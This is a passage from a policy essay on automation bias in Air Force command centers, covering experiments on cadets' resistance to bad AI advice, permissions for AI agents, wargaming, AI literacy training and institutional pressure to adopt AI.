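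The cadets' resistance to bad advice looks real, though its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 percent, about what guessing would give. Somebody who can recognize the aircraft has less reason to listen to a wrong adviser. But cadets still resisted bad advice more than civilians after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. The researchers credit West Point's training but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when many more people had seen chatbots give wrong answers confidently.

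The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as justified confidence, but the well-tested adviser in the experiment was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were trusting a label. In service, such a label would deserve trust only if the testing had been done properly, so Tate's demand for evidence applies here too.

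In this design, people give a first answer before they see the advice, as Endsley recommended. The advice evidently still misled some of them, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Nobody received the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order helped.

Unlike these cadets, battle managers are airmen with experience of the job, which should help. They also handle many problems at once for hours, work with software that is right far more than half the time, and often can't find the right answer by looking harder. Reliable software may make bias worse. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors from this bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter a lot to someone waiting for a screen to show a threat. Horowitz told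 Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed what training could do.

In a civilian experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people checked facts online with the help of an AI's predictions. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, which suggests that a tired officer might do the same with a confident display. They also gave the predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. The policy that worked best let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. A command center could use that policy for refueling schedules, but using it for attacks would remove the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires, or at least make it hard to identify.

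Accidents are a useful supplement to experiments, because participants in an experiment don't fear for their lives. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes cases involving Tesla's autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defense. It finds that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and it recommends changing training, design and procedures together.

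### Narrow uses, permissions and training

Air Force leaders have proposed several answers to the problem. Cropsey prefers narrow uses, where officers "still have a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, as he told a September 2025 conference. He said the best uses depend on how complex the problem is, how well a person can connect inputs to outputs, and how far people trust the model.

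Restricting AI to problems on which officers already have good judgment is a sensible place to start, but those are the problems on which they need it least. Half of the operators' own plans in DASH 3 would not have worked, so their intuition was a poor test of any plan there. At the same conference, Ryan Tseng of Shield AI suggested another kind of limit, walling off an aircraft's flight controls and other critical systems from the complex AI. In a command center, the equivalent might be a separate, simple program that rejects any plan without enough fuel or with the wrong seeker for the weather. It would not need an officer's intuition, but it could catch only mistakes that somebody had thought of.

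By September 2026 the discussion had moved on to agents, software that carries out a series of tasks instead of answering one question. Tucker reported that agents would require changes, including to doctrine and permissions. Doctrine would define what agents are for and who is responsible for them, and permissions would set what each agent may do without asking. For example, an agent might be allowed to collect weather reports freely and book a tanker unless an officer objects within a minute, but never to send an attack order.

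Army Cyber Command already ties its AI agents' permissions to their performance, as calibrated trust requires. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described how staff ask of each task whether to let the agent do it alone or have a human check. They watch the agents' work, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. For now, a human remains in the loop for everything. This approach works best where staff can see results within hours, as they often can on a computer network. It would be slower for war plans, most of which are never carried out.

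Wargames could supply some of the missing results. Eliahu Niewood, who runs the Air Force's Studies and Analysis division, said on November 30, 2026 that the service would use its tools for exploring courses of action on both the American and the enemy side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also hopes AI can imitate individual commanders and so capture some of the confusion of war. Officers could then see hundreds of plans succeed or fail. But if similar software advises the Americans and plays the enemy, the advice will look better in the game than it would against a real opponent, because both sides will share the same assumptions. Niewood acknowledged part of this problem, saying adversaries may think and apply technology differently.

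Training is the most popular answer. *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* (Collins, 2026) describes a June 2026 plan that would give the entire force a baseline of AI literacy. The think tank RAND proposed more targeted training, with short certificates in AI and data for officers, fitted to each career field (Military Times, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, 2026). RAND also recommended testing the certificates and measuring the results first, because few military organizations have assessed such programs.

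That caution is justified, because a little knowledge of AI may make matters worse. The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a survey of 9,000 adults, who took the same aircraft test. People with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent of the time for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short AI literacy course might therefore move an airman from the least knowledgeable group into the middle one. The survey compared different people instead of following anyone through a course, so this is only a possibility to test.

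### Pressure to adopt

The Air Force released an AI strategy in April 2026 that aims to make the service an "AI-first force", according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Unveils AI, Data Strategies* (2026). The strategy's five priorities include accelerating an AI-first culture and modernizing assurance, the work of establishing that systems are trustworthy. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, then issued a plan that calls for measures of trustworthiness. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the command must inventory its AI uses, organize and train before it equips its staff more widely, and meet the criteria for each phase before starting the next.

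A command center's culture can shift toward relying on AI advice before testing has shown that the advice is reliable. Kahn and colleagues warn that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organization will cause harm even if no individual is biased. In a hypothetical squadron, the commander tracks what share of the software's plans each crew adopts. A lieutenant who rejects a sound plan has to explain herself, while one who approves a bad plan can blame the software. Adoption will rise, and the commander may report that trust has grown, although he has measured only compliance.

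The names used for AI could add to the pressure. Under an executive order from September 2026, federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence" in their official documents. Shaw's group found that calling a machine a "teammate" raised people's trust in it without improving their scores. Nobody has tested the new term in the same way, but it implies greater ability than "teammate" does.

The counterargument is that delay also leads to deaths. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury (Seck, 2026). He said that necessity had driven his command to use the machine-learning tools it had. If the command had waited for a complete assurance case, some of the crews of those aircraft might have died. Conley's claim is harder to verify than an Auto GCAS save, in which the flight record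 shows an aircraft heading for the ground, but a commander in combat has good reason to notice which tools protect his aircraft.

Lawfare makes the argument with a civilian example. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving tests after one fatal crash but changed nothing in response to the more than 1,000 people human drivers killed on the state's roads that year. Uber's cars drove far fewer miles, so the comparison does not show that they were safer, but it does show how much less attention the failures of the existing method get. In DASH 3, the existing method produced unworkable plans about half the time.

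Software has also reduced the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. With far fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong, each of the 20 has to be much better at noticing.

The Air Force could test whether its officers still notice bad plans. During exercises, instructors could mix plans they know are bad into the software's proposals, then count how often officers reject those and how often they reject good ones. Those two rates determine whether an officer's overrides help or hurt, as in the earlier example of targets and decoys. The test would also quickly reveal a squadron that approves everything, however high its trust ratings.
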